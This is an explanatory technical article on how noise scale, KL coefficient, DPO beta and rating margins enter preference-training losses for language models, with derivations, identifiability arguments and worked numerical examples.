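# What the temperature, margin and beta parameters in preference objectives mean

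## How preferences become a training loss, and where the parameters enter

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons between answers instead of examples to copy. A person, or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training turns these picks into a loss, a number it tries to make small by changing the model's weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and Atari players on human choices between clips one or two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to text with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and added a penalty that most later methods have kept in some form.

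The losses contain a few numbers that the developer has to choose, and researchers disagree about what they mean. Some treat them as a measure of how reliable the annotators are, some as how strongly the loss holds the model to its earlier behaviour, and others as a setting of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the model's weights. A developer who thinks a number describes annotators will set it by studying them, while one who thinks it works like a learning rate will try several values and keep the best.

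### From one choice to a reward model

Suppose an annotator compares two answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A is short and correct, while answer B is longer and contains a mistake. The annotator picks A, which makes A the chosen answer and B the rejected one. A second annotator might pick B, and so might the first when less careful, so any loss needs a model of how annotators make wrong choices.

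The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward, and makes the chance of a choice depend only on the difference between the two scores. Call that difference the reward gap, d. Then

P(annotator picks A) = sigmoid(d / s), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the noise scale s sets how random choices are for a given gap. With d = 1 and s = 1, the annotator picks the better answer 73% of the time. Halving s raises that to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%. When d = 0, the annotator picks each answer 50% of the time, whatever s is.

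*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains the formula by assuming that the annotator perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks whichever answer looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly Bradley-Terry, and s is the size of the errors. Christiano and colleagues compare the reward to an Elo rating in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. They also assume a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because real people keep making some mistakes even when the gap in reward is enormous. This caps the probability of a correct choice at 95%, which no value of s can do.

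Nobody observes the hidden scores. A reward model, usually a language model with one numerical output bolted on, has to guess them, and it learns by minimising

reward-model loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all pairs. The purpose is to find the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. If the model gives both answers the same score, the loss on that pair is 0.69. Scoring the chosen answer one point higher brings it down to 0.31, and one point lower pushes it up to 1.31.

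The noise scale does not appear in this loss because the standard form sets s = 1. This is mostly a choice of unit for the reward rather than a claim about annotators, since choices depend only on the ratio d/s. Christiano et al. and Ziegler et al. both rescale their rewards to a fixed spread.

Annotators often record how much better the chosen answer was as well as which one it was. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, uses four grades running from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and converts the grade into a rating margin m inside the loss:

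loss with rating margin = −log sigmoid(d − m).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a chosen answer rated 5 out of 5 and a rejected one rated 2, so that m = 3. The reward model must then score the chosen answer three points higher just to get the loss of 0.69 that a tie would give without the margin.

### From a reward model to a trained language model

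A reward model only grades. The second stage trains the language model to write answers that get good grades, and without restraint it will drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. The restraint uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p has moved from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = the average of log(p(y) / q(y)) over answers y drawn from p.

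The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If a model used to give two answers equal probability and now gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37.

In reinforcement learning a "policy" is a rule for choosing outputs, and a language model counts as one. The reference policy is the model before preference training. The KL-regularised objective is then to maximise

average reward − lambda × KL(trained model ‖ reference policy),

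which trades higher scores against departure from the reference. The weight lambda is the KL coefficient. Ziegler and colleagues list several jobs for the penalty. It preserves variety in the outputs, and it keeps the model in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their style experiments it also did part of the task itself: annotators judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

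Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is its reference probability times e^(r/lambda), rescaled so that everything sums to one. Read backwards, this expresses the reward through the model: r equals lambda times the log of how much training has multiplied the answer's probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the reward gap. Putting the result into Bradley-Terry gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

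DPO loss = −log sigmoid(beta × Delta),

Delta = log[trained(chosen) / reference(chosen)] − log[trained(rejected) / reference(rejected)].

The loss fits the language model to the choices directly, by ordinary supervised training on a fixed dataset. Delta, the log-ratio gap, is the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's under the trained model, less the same difference under the reference policy. Suppose training starts from the reference policy and raises the log-probability of the chosen answer from −40 to −39 while lowering that of the rejected one from −38 to −41. Delta is then 1 + 3 = 4, and with beta at 0.1 the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, it would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected one's by 5.

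Rafailov and colleagues set the noise scale s to 1, so their beta equals the KL coefficient lambda. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, keeps s in the derivation and gets beta = lambda/s.

Margins turn up in this family of losses too. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) adds one to DPO on the ground that Bradley-Terry gives the probability of a preference and not its extent. *SimPO* (2024) proposes a loss that drops the reference policy, replaces log-ratios with the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word), and subtracts a constant target margin, gamma. In the notation of *RainbowPO* (2024), slightly rearranged, it is

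SimPO loss = −log sigmoid(beta × [average log-probability of chosen − average log-probability of rejected] − gamma).

The developer picks gamma once and applies it to every pair, whereas m varies with the annotator's grade.

| Symbol | Name | Where it sits | What people commonly say a larger value does |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | noise scale | sigmoid(d / s) | makes choices more random |
| lambda | KL coefficient | reward − lambda × KL | keeps the model closer to the reference policy |
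| beta | DPO beta | −log sigmoid(beta × Delta) | keeps the model closer to the reference policy (some say the reverse) |
| m | rating margin | −log sigmoid(d − m) | spreads the reward model's scores further apart |
| gamma | target margin | −log sigmoid(beta × [...] − gamma) | forces a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers |

### One letter with opposite meanings

Beta is easy to misread in this literature because it has two common meanings. In work on learning rewards from human behaviour, it usually stands for the rationality coefficient, 1/s. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models a person as picking each option with probability proportional to e^(beta × reward). A larger beta makes these choices less random. As *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains, the person chooses at random when beta = 0 and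 always chooses the best option as beta goes to infinity. In language-model training, beta more often stands for the KL coefficient, as in *β-DPO* (2024), and a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference policy.

These two betas have opposite effects in the exponent, where the rationality coefficient multiplies the reward gap and the KL coefficient divides it. With a reward gap of 1, a chooser with rationality coefficient 10 favours the better option by about 22,000 to 1, while a KL-regularised model with KL coefficient 10 multiplies the reference policy's odds by only 1.105. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that a chooser with rationality coefficient beta behaves like someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by 1/beta. Weighting the reward by beta is therefore equivalent to weighting the penalty or bonus by 1/beta.

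Sometimes both conventions appear in a single derivation. *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) introduces beta as the weight on the KL term, which should give an optimal policy proportional to the reference times e^(r/beta). The paper instead writes e^(beta × r), carries the inverted beta into the formula for the reward, and then states the DPO loss in its normal form, which does not follow from the previous two lines. Training uses the normal loss, so the error probably did not affect the experiments, but a reader who took the meaning of beta from the middle of the derivation would mistake it for its reciprocal.

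People also disagree about what DPO beta does even when the notation is consistent. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 79.5% at beta = 0.5 to 92.0% at beta = 3.0, and attributes the gain to a stronger KL constraint that kept the model near a good reference. In *SP^2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite effect, with larger values enforcing stronger updates and smaller ones anchoring the model more tightly to the reference. The accuracy figures can't resolve the disagreement, because the number of training epochs (passes over the data) rose from 500 to 2,000 along with beta, and either a tighter constraint or longer training could explain the gain. Both descriptions may also be right, one about where training would end and the other about how fast it moves.

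### Three readings and their tests

On the first reading, the parameter measures how confident or consistent annotators are. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) takes this reading. It uses a language model to estimate how likely each human choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, then lowers the rationality coefficient for the suspect choices. If this reading is right, we should be able to estimate the parameter by asking several people about the same pair, and the estimate should rise and fall with their agreement.

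Ziegler and colleagues collected such data by having five different labelers answer 5% of their queries. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study in which labelers on an instruction-following task agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To see roughly how repeated labels can be used to estimate d/s, suppose every pair had the same reward gap and each annotator independently picked the better answer with probability p. Two annotators would then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of about 73% means p is near 0.84 and d/s is near 1.65. Real pairs vary too much for this value to be used in practice.

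Agreement also depends on who is choosing. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, researchers choosing among four answers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their paid labelers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Guessing would match 25% of the time. A parameter that measures consistency should change when the pool of annotators does. If developers choose it by benchmark score and the best value stays the same when agreement changes, the parameter is measuring something other than consistency.

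On the second reading, the parameter is the strength of a prior. The reference policy is the starting belief, the preference data are the evidence, and the parameter determines how much evidence it takes to move the model. Lambert states this reading plainly in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, writing that beta in DPO "set[s] explicitly" the KL distance. We can test this by training several times at each parameter value, with different random seeds and training schedules but the same data and reward. Runs with the same value should finish at about the same divergence from the reference policy, and raising the value should steadily reduce that divergence. If runs with the same value give widely scattered results, the parameter influences the distance without fixing it. The reward has to stay on the same scale because r and lambda enter the exact solution only as the ratio r/lambda.

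The third reading treats the parameter as an optimization setting. Kruzhilov points out that under plain stochastic gradient descent, reducing DPO beta shrinks the updates much as a lower learning rate would. This reading can be tested by changing the parameter in one run, and changing only the learning rate or the length of training in another. If the second run can reproduce the first one's final model, the parameter had no effect that ordinary training settings couldn't produce.

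When applying the substitution test, it matters where training stops. The population optimum is the solution a loss would reach with unlimited data, a flexible enough model and complete training. The learning rate doesn't affect that solution, so a parameter that changes it must do more than control optimization. But actual runs use finite data and often stop after one or two passes over it, well short of any optimum. A parameter that sets the strength of a prior in theory can therefore act mostly like a learning rate in practice.

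## Why choices alone cannot separate strong preferences from consistent annotators

Two annotators may each pick answer A over answer B nine times out of ten, even though one thinks A is far better and judges carelessly while the other thinks A is slightly better and judges with great care. Their choices look the same because choices reflect strength of preference and consistency together. This is a problem for the first reading, which treats the noise scale as a measure of annotators' consistency.

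### Where the sigmoid comes from

The Gumbel errors behind Bradley-Terry belong to what economists call a random-utility model, which they use to study how people choose between products or travel routes. If e is the error in perceiving an answer's reward r, the annotator picks A when

r(A) + e(A) > r(B) + e(B), or equivalently e(B) < d + e(A),

where d = r(A) − r(B).

Suppose the two errors are independent and both follow a Gumbel distribution with scale s, so that an error falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x/s)). If e(A) happens to equal x, then A wins with probability exp(−e^(−(d + x)/s)). The overall chance is the average of this over every value that e(A) could take. Substituting t = e^(−x/s) turns the average into an easy integral:

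P(annotator picks A) = ∫ e^(−t) × e^(−t × e^(−d/s)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

= 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s)) = sigmoid(d/s).

The formulas in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a travel-forecasting reference, give these errors a standard deviation of about 1.28 × s. The Gumbel distribution also has a mean above zero, but this mean is the same for both answers, so it cancels.

Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula for a person who perceives values correctly but settles for an option that is good enough. They fix the person's average shortfall from the best reward and otherwise make the choice as random as possible. A larger shortfall then corresponds to a smaller rationality coefficient, 1/s. So even if we knew s, we couldn't tell whether the annotator misjudges answers or just doesn't try very hard to find the best one.

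### Why s = 1 is a choice of units

Multiplying every reward and the noise scale by the same constant c leaves the choice probability unchanged, because sigmoid(cd / cs) = sigmoid(d/s). Choices therefore cannot determine the value of c, no matter how many are collected.

If annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, and the log of the odds, which equals the reward gap d divided by the noise scale s, is about 2.2. Either doubling the noise scale or halving the reward gap would halve d/s to 1.1, which lowers the odds to 3 to 1, so annotators would choose A 75% of the time.

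| Reward gap d | Noise scale s | d/s | Annotators choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 4.4 | 2 | 2.2 | 90% |

Somebody who sees the rate drop from 90% to 75% can't tell whether the annotators got sloppier or the answers got closer in quality.

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if enough data of the right kind would determine its value. The noise scale is not identifiable from choices, which is why the standard loss can leave it out. Horter and colleagues describe standard methods as treating the rationality coefficient as a fixed number that captures the overall noisiness of human feedback. That fairly describes its role in the formula, but nobody set it to 1 by measuring that noisiness. Suppose a developer trains a reward model with s = 1, finds that its scores have a standard deviation of 3, and divides them all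 by 3. The noise scale that fits the rescaled scores is 1/3, though the annotators have not changed.

*Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, sets the scale to 1 for the same reason and warns that a parameter can exist without being identifiable. Annotators do differ in how consistent they are, but their choices don't fix a unit for measuring that consistency.

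Utility can also be measured in other units. EPFL's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a worked example on travel choices, fixes the coefficient on cost at −1 instead of fixing the scale, so utility is in Swiss francs and the scale has to be estimated. An estimated scale of 10 francs would mean that travellers pick an option worth 10 francs more to them 73% of the time. Preference data for language models normally contain no price or other quantity with a familiar unit in which to measure utility.

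### The same problem in econometrics

The same problem arises in models of consumer choice. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, pointed out that the scale of utility in these models is inversely related to the variance of the errors. If two groups have identical tastes but one chooses more erratically, the fitted coefficients for the erratic group will be smaller. A researcher who compares the raw coefficients will wrongly conclude that the erratic group cares less about everything.

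Suppose reward depends on correctness and brevity, and a model fitted to expert annotators' choices gives them weights of 2.0 and 0.5. Fitted to crowd workers' choices, the same model gives 1.0 and 0.25. Correctness counts four times as much as brevity in both groups, so the crowd workers might care half as much about each, or they might share the experts' values and choose with twice the noise. Both explanations fit the weights equally well. If the crowd's weights had been 1.0 and 0.5, noise alone could not explain the difference, because no single multiplier turns one set of weights into the other. The groups would have to differ in what they value.

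Swait and Louviere propose a test that separates whether two groups have the same scale from whether they have the same underlying parameters. If the parameters are the same, comparing the groups can show that one is twice as noisy as the other, but not how noisy either group is.

This limits what we can learn about annotators from agreement rates. Agreement on a pair depends on d/s, so it can fall because annotators became less careful or because the two answers became closer in quality. As language models improve and both answers in a typical pair are good, agreement could drop even if annotators are as careful as before. Comparing two pools of annotators on the same pairs removes this problem, but only if both pools have the same reward gaps in mind.

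*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) considers the case where noise differs from person to person. Many published papers claimed to have measured such differences separately from differences in taste, and Hess and Train say these claims are wrong. In one of their examples, household appliance buyers who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap financing, while people who dislike borrowing may want the rebate and not the loan. Differences in noise push both responses up or down together. If the estimated correlation between the two responses is 0.3, the data can't show how much of it comes from taste and how much from noise. A model that allows only differences in noise will attribute the whole pattern to noise.

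They also define noise relative to the researcher's model, so a person's choices look random to the extent that they depend on factors the model omits. An annotator who reliably prefers funny answers will look erratic if the reward model can't detect humour. Even with the unit settled, s would therefore depend on the reward model as well as on annotator quality, and a better reward model could lower it without any change in the annotator.

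### What noisy choices do reveal

Noise also carries information about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines which reward functions would remain possible after unlimited data of a given kind. It shows that choices with Boltzmann noise, which follow the sigmoid rule above, reveal more about the reward than choices with no mistakes.

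Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. An annotator who never errs ranks them A, B, C, and would do the same if A's reward were 10, so error-free rankings show only the order of the rewards. An annotator with s = 1 picks A over B 73% of the time in the first case and 99.99% of the time in the second. The rate of mistakes therefore gives cardinal information about how far apart the rewards are.

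Training requires that information because it maximises average reward. Suppose one model always gives answer B, and another gives A half the time and C the other half. Both average 1 under the first set of rewards, but under the second set the model that mixes A and C averages 5, which makes it better. A ranking of the three answers therefore can't determine which model is preferable.

The proof recovers the reward from choice frequencies. Skalse and colleagues work with agents that act over many steps, and let the annotator compare any two stretches of behaviour. One of the stretches can be empty, with a reward of zero. If p is the chance that the annotator prefers a single step to the empty stretch, then in the present notation

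reward of the step = s × log(p / (1 − p)).

Repeating this for every possible step recovers the whole reward function. But the formula multiplies each reward by s, and the theorem assumes s is known. For a step preferred 90% of the time, the reward is 2.2 if s = 1 and 22 if s = 10. If s is unknown, the rewards can be recovered only up to a shared unknown multiplier.

As long as s is the same for every pair, choices still determine the ratios between reward gaps. A pair that splits 90–10 has twice the reward gap of one that splits 75–25, whatever s is. Annotators of language models compare full answers to the same prompt, so there is no empty answer to define zero reward, but the zero point cancels when the reward of one answer is subtracted from that of another.

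Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. Under the sigmoid, the reward gap implied by a 99–1 split is 4.2 times the gap implied by a 75–25 split, while under normally distributed errors it is 3.4 times. The choice of error distribution therefore changes the relative sizes of the rewards, and people may not follow either distribution. The formula also requires an accurate p. With a single label on a pair, p is 0 or 1 and the implied gap is infinite.

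### What it takes to fix the scale

Several methods estimate rewards and noise together, but each uses something besides the choices, and its estimate of s is only as reliable as that addition.

The easiest addition is a constraint on the rewards. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) model a user's taste as a weighted mix of known reward functions (29 for radiology summaries), with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Multiplying the weights and the temperature (their name for the noise scale) by the same constant wouldn't change any choice, but the weights would no longer sum to one, so only one combination of weights and temperature fits the choices. This assumes that the reward functions cover what the user cares about. The compared outputs must also differ in enough ways, because choices can't show how much a user values a combination of rewards that was always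 equal for both outputs.

The resulting temperature is a poor measure of the user's consistency, because Shen and colleagues divide each pair's reward differences by the largest of them before fitting. Two pairs whose differences are in the same proportions therefore get the same predicted choice probability, even if one pair's differences are larger. This does little harm for their purpose, since they average over the temperature and use only the relative weights to decide how to merge several specialised models into one for that user. These weights were enough to personalise a model. With 100 comparisons per simulated user, the merged models beat an equal-weight merge in 91.7% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 77.1% on image captions and 64.3% on stories.

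*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) examines what happens when the constraint is wrong in competitive games, where the same ambiguity arises because a careful player with little at stake behaves like an erratic player with a lot at stake. The paper fixes the overall size of the reward parameters and then estimates the temperature. In one simulation, the true size was 5 and the true temperature was 2, and the assumed size ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. By the paper's formula, the estimated temperature changes in proportion, from 0.2 to 20, so an analyst who picks the constraint for convenience also determines the temperature estimate. The estimates of the relative importance of the different reward features stayed accurate throughout.

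A second approach collects judgments of single answers. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) model each answer's reward as normally distributed, with its own mean and spread. Pairwise choices can't determine the scale here either, since multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive constant leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two anchors, labels that record whether an answer clears a low threshold for quality and whether it clears a high one.

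If an answer's reward follows a normal curve, the rates at which it clears two known thresholds determine its mean and spread. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer clears the low one 93% of the time and the high one 69% of the time. The thresholds are then 1.5 and 0.5 standard deviations below the mean. They are one unit of reward apart, so the spread is 1 and the mean is 1.5. If the rates are instead 77% and 60%, the thresholds are 0.75 and 0.25 standard deviations below the mean, so the mean is still 1.5 but the spread is 2.

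The distance between the thresholds now sets the unit. If the high threshold had been set at 10, every mean and spread would be ten times larger. The method also assumes that the thresholds don't vary, so that "good" means the same thing for every prompt and judge.

For real preference data, Fang and colleagues derived the anchor labels from the scores of an external reward model or a language-model judge, and placed the thresholds at quantiles of those scores. The fitted spreads therefore depend partly on the external scorer and aren't a clean measure of human disagreement. Their method beat the alternatives on four datasets in which annotators often disagree, and in simulation it recovered means and spreads that methods using only preferences could not. The simulation is better evidence for identification because the true spreads were known.

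The most direct remedy is a calibration reward. Kaufmann and colleagues say the rationality coefficient cannot be estimated without one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* describes a procedure in which researchers give people a known reward function, ask them to choose according to it, and find the coefficient that makes their choices most probable. For instance, annotators could be told that each correct fact in an answer earns one point. If one answer earns two more points than the other and annotators pick it 88% of the time, then d/s is 2. Since d is 2 points, s is 1 point.

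This exercise measures how consistently a person applies somebody else's scoring rule, in a unit everyone understands. A person who counts facts reliably may be less consistent when asked which of two condolence letters is kinder, and the points in the exercise can't be converted into whatever that person values in a letter. The paper says that the calibration phase favours simplicity over practicality, and suggests that one could instead fit the coefficient while averaging over possible reward functions. That removes the artificial task, but the researcher must then specify in advance how large rewards are likely to be, and this assumption sets the unit.

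### When attention varies between comparisons

All of this assumed one noise scale for every pair, or at least a spread that belongs to each answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers annotators who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. In this model

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × d.

Attention acts as 1/s, but its value can differ between comparisons. The default covers habits unrelated to the quality being judged, such as favouring the first answer or the more familiar format. The gap d is the one the annotator would report after considering everything relevant.

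The model separates two kinds of hard comparison. Two answers may be hard to tell apart because they are about equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that is difficult to notice, as when a fluent medical answer gives the wrong dose. Annotators may split close to 50–50 on both kinds of pair, and a standard reward model will assign both a small reward gap, which is a dangerous mistake in the second case.

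If attention is equal across all comparisons and there are no defaults, the model reduces to the scale problem above, where the fitted rewards are the true ones times a constant. If attention varies, the choices determine much less about the rewards. Suppose annotators choose A over B 75% of the time, so the log-odds are 1.1. The reward gap could be 1.1 with attention at 1, or 11 with attention at 0.1. It could even be −1, meaning that B is better, with attention at 1 and a default of 2.1 in A's favour. Xing proves that for any rewards and any attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. If defaults are ruled out, the data determine which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much.

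Neither more labels nor a larger reward model helps, because each label gives information only about the sum in the formula, not about how that sum divides into its parts. A Bayesian prior can select one explanation, but if that explanation is wrong, the choices won't correct it.

Fitting Bradley-Terry anyway can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is last. Suppose annotators see each pair equally often and pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is obvious next to B. The majority is right on every pair. But over 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 128 times in total and A only 120. When each pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B first.

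Data of this kind break a testable condition of Bradley-Terry, that the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. Xing looked for such mismatches in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Mismatches made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where Bradley-Terry held and the only noise was from sampling. Under these simulations, the probability of a result that large was 0.008.

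This is decent evidence that no single score per model fits the votes exactly, but the misfit is small, at roughly 0.001 bits per comparison after allowing for sampling noise. It is weak evidence about annotators' attention, because combining votes from many prompts and many people can produce the same mismatches, and Xing says the test does not establish the cause. Finding no misfit would not have ruled out annotator bias either. If annotators give every concise answer the same undeserved bonus, the log-odds still add up perfectly and the bonus goes into the reward unnoticed.

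Low attention increases the number of labels needed even in the best case, where its level is known and there are no defaults. Suppose we only need to decide which of two answers is better, with a gap of 1 in one direction or the other and at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's bound, this takes at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1. Xing therefore suggests studying how more time, better access to information and AI assistance change what a comparison reveals, and recording response times alongside the choices.

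## Margins taken from annotators' strength ratings

To use strength ratings in the loss, developers have to convert words into numbers. For Llama 2, Meta tried converting "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure" into margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and also into margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used three grades, scored 1, 2 and 3, with no option for a tie. With the noise scale set to 1, a gap of 1 means that annotators pick the better answer 73% of the time and a gap of 3 means 95%, but we can't tell from a rating of "significantly better" which of these the annotator had in mind.

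Other developers score each answer separately and subtract, as in the earlier example of answers rated 5 and 2. This gives different numbers from rating the strength of the preference directly. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment on the same answers, and the two correlated at 0.90. But annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, and subtraction would set m = 0 for all of those pairs. Most developers avoid the problem by keeping only the direction of the preference. Lambert writes that using its strength "has not converged as a standard practice".

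### Three losses that papers call margins

The rating can enter the loss in several places:

margin loss = −log sigmoid(d − m)

scaled loss = −m × log sigmoid(d)

DPO loss with an offset = −log sigmoid(beta × Delta − offset).

In the random-utility model, subtracting a margin m inside the sigmoid gives the probability that A appears to lead by more than m. This probability is sigmoid(d − m), where d is the true gap, because the difference between two Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution. With a true gap of 1, A appears to lead by more than 1 half the time and by more than 3 12% of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* proves the same result with beta × Delta in place of the reward gap, so its offset is a margin applied directly to the language model.

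Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss as Scaled Bradley-Terry. Here m is a sample weight, so a pair rated "much better" counts three times. The model of how people choose doesn't change.

A pair rated m = 3 illustrates how these losses differ in training. The strength with which each loss pushes the gap d upwards is the negative of its derivative with respect to d.

| Current gap d | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
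|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (badly wrong) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.007 |

The scaled loss has its largest gradient on badly misranked pairs, and the gradient becomes small once a pair is ranked correctly. The margin loss has about the same gradient as the plain loss on badly misranked pairs, but it keeps a larger gradient on pairs that are already ranked correctly. When the score difference is well above the margin m, subtracting m from it is nearly the same as multiplying the loss by e^m, so a margin of 3 acts like a weight of about 20.

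Wang and colleagues defend their scaled loss by comparing its values with those of the margin loss. When the model scores A above B by 1 and annotators called A much better, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They worry that such a high loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from it. But training depends on the slope of the loss, which is nearly the same for both here, and both losses widen the gap between A and B, so any harm would have to come through the effect on other pairs.

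### Why none of them is the probability of the rating

The plain loss is the negative log of the probability of the annotator's choice, so minimising it recovers choice rates. To recover rating rates in the same way, the loss would have to be the negative log of the probability of the rating the annotator gave, and the probabilities of all possible ratings would have to sum to one.

The margin expression fails that test because a lead of more than 3 is also a lead of more than 1 and of more than 2, so it is counted three times. With Wang and colleagues' three grades in each direction, the six terms, sigmoid(d − m) for A and sigmoid(−d − m) for B, sum to 0.87 when d = 0 and to 2.14 when d = 3. Because the total grows with the gap, the model can lower its loss by widening gaps beyond what the choices support.

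The scaled loss is the negative log of sigmoid(d)^m, and sigmoid(d)^m is the probability that m independent annotators would all pick A. But the loss is applied to a single answer from one annotator.

A genuine likelihood would divide the scale into intervals. Suppose annotators say "slightly better" when they perceive a lead between 0 and 1, "better" between 1 and 2, and "much better" above 2. With d = 1, the probabilities of the three ratings in A's favour are

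sigmoid(1) − sigmoid(0) = 23%,

sigmoid(0) − sigmoid(−1) = 23%,

sigmoid(−1) = 27%,

and the remaining 27% goes to ratings in favour of B. Statisticians call this an ordered logit model. Under it, "slightly better" is most probable when d = 0.5 and becomes less probable as the gap grows, so the label can tell the model that a gap is too large. A margin loss never does that, because −log sigmoid(d − m) keeps falling as d rises. Only the top grade has the same form in both models, since it has no upper limit. The cut-offs should also come from the data, as annotators may not use the words at evenly spaced points.

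*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes close to providing a likelihood for labels like "slightly better". Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and the probability that A wins is the probability that A's rating is higher than B's. Those distributions would also give the probability of each difference between ratings. But the method trains on which answer won and on optional labels of good, normal or bad for single answers, so it doesn't provide a likelihood for "slightly better" either.

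### How a margin inflates the fitted gap

Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability p, and the same margin m applies whichever answer wins. The average loss on the pair is

−p × log sigmoid(d − m) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−d − m).

Setting its slope to zero gives

p × (1 + e^(−d − m)) = (1 − p) × (1 + e^(d − m)).

With p = 0.75, the solutions are:

| Margin m | Fitted gap d | sigmoid(d) |
|---|---|---|
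| 0 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.78 | 86% |
| 3 | 3.70 | 98% |

Three in four annotators preferred A, but reading the m = 3 model in the usual way gives a rate of 98%. Someone who knows m can recover the true rate from the equation, but the next stage of training doesn't make this correction. With a KL coefficient of 1, the exact solution multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by e^d, which is 3 without the margin and about 40 with it.

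The margin inflates the fitted gap unevenly. If annotators split 50–50 on a pair, the gap stays at zero for any margin, but if they split 55–45, a margin of m = 3 raises it from 0.20 to 1.55. A slim majority can therefore produce a large gap. If everyone prefers the same answer, the fitted gap is infinite with or without a margin, and the margin affects only how training approaches it.

When both camps give the same rating m, the scaled loss leaves the gap at 1.10 whatever the value of m, because the weight multiplies both sides of the equation and cancels. Suppose instead that the 75% who prefer A call it slightly better (m = 1) and the 25% who prefer B call it much better (m = 3). The scaled loss then gives each camp a total weight of 0.75, so the fitted gap is zero. Using the same numbers as margins gives a gap of 1.71 in favour of A, slightly below the 1.78 when both camps said "slightly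 better". The choice of loss therefore also affects whether a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

### Reward models trained on human ratings

Meta compared its two margin schemes with no margin by measuring how often the Llama 2 helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on held-out pairs.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
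|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small (up to 1) | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large (up to 3) | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

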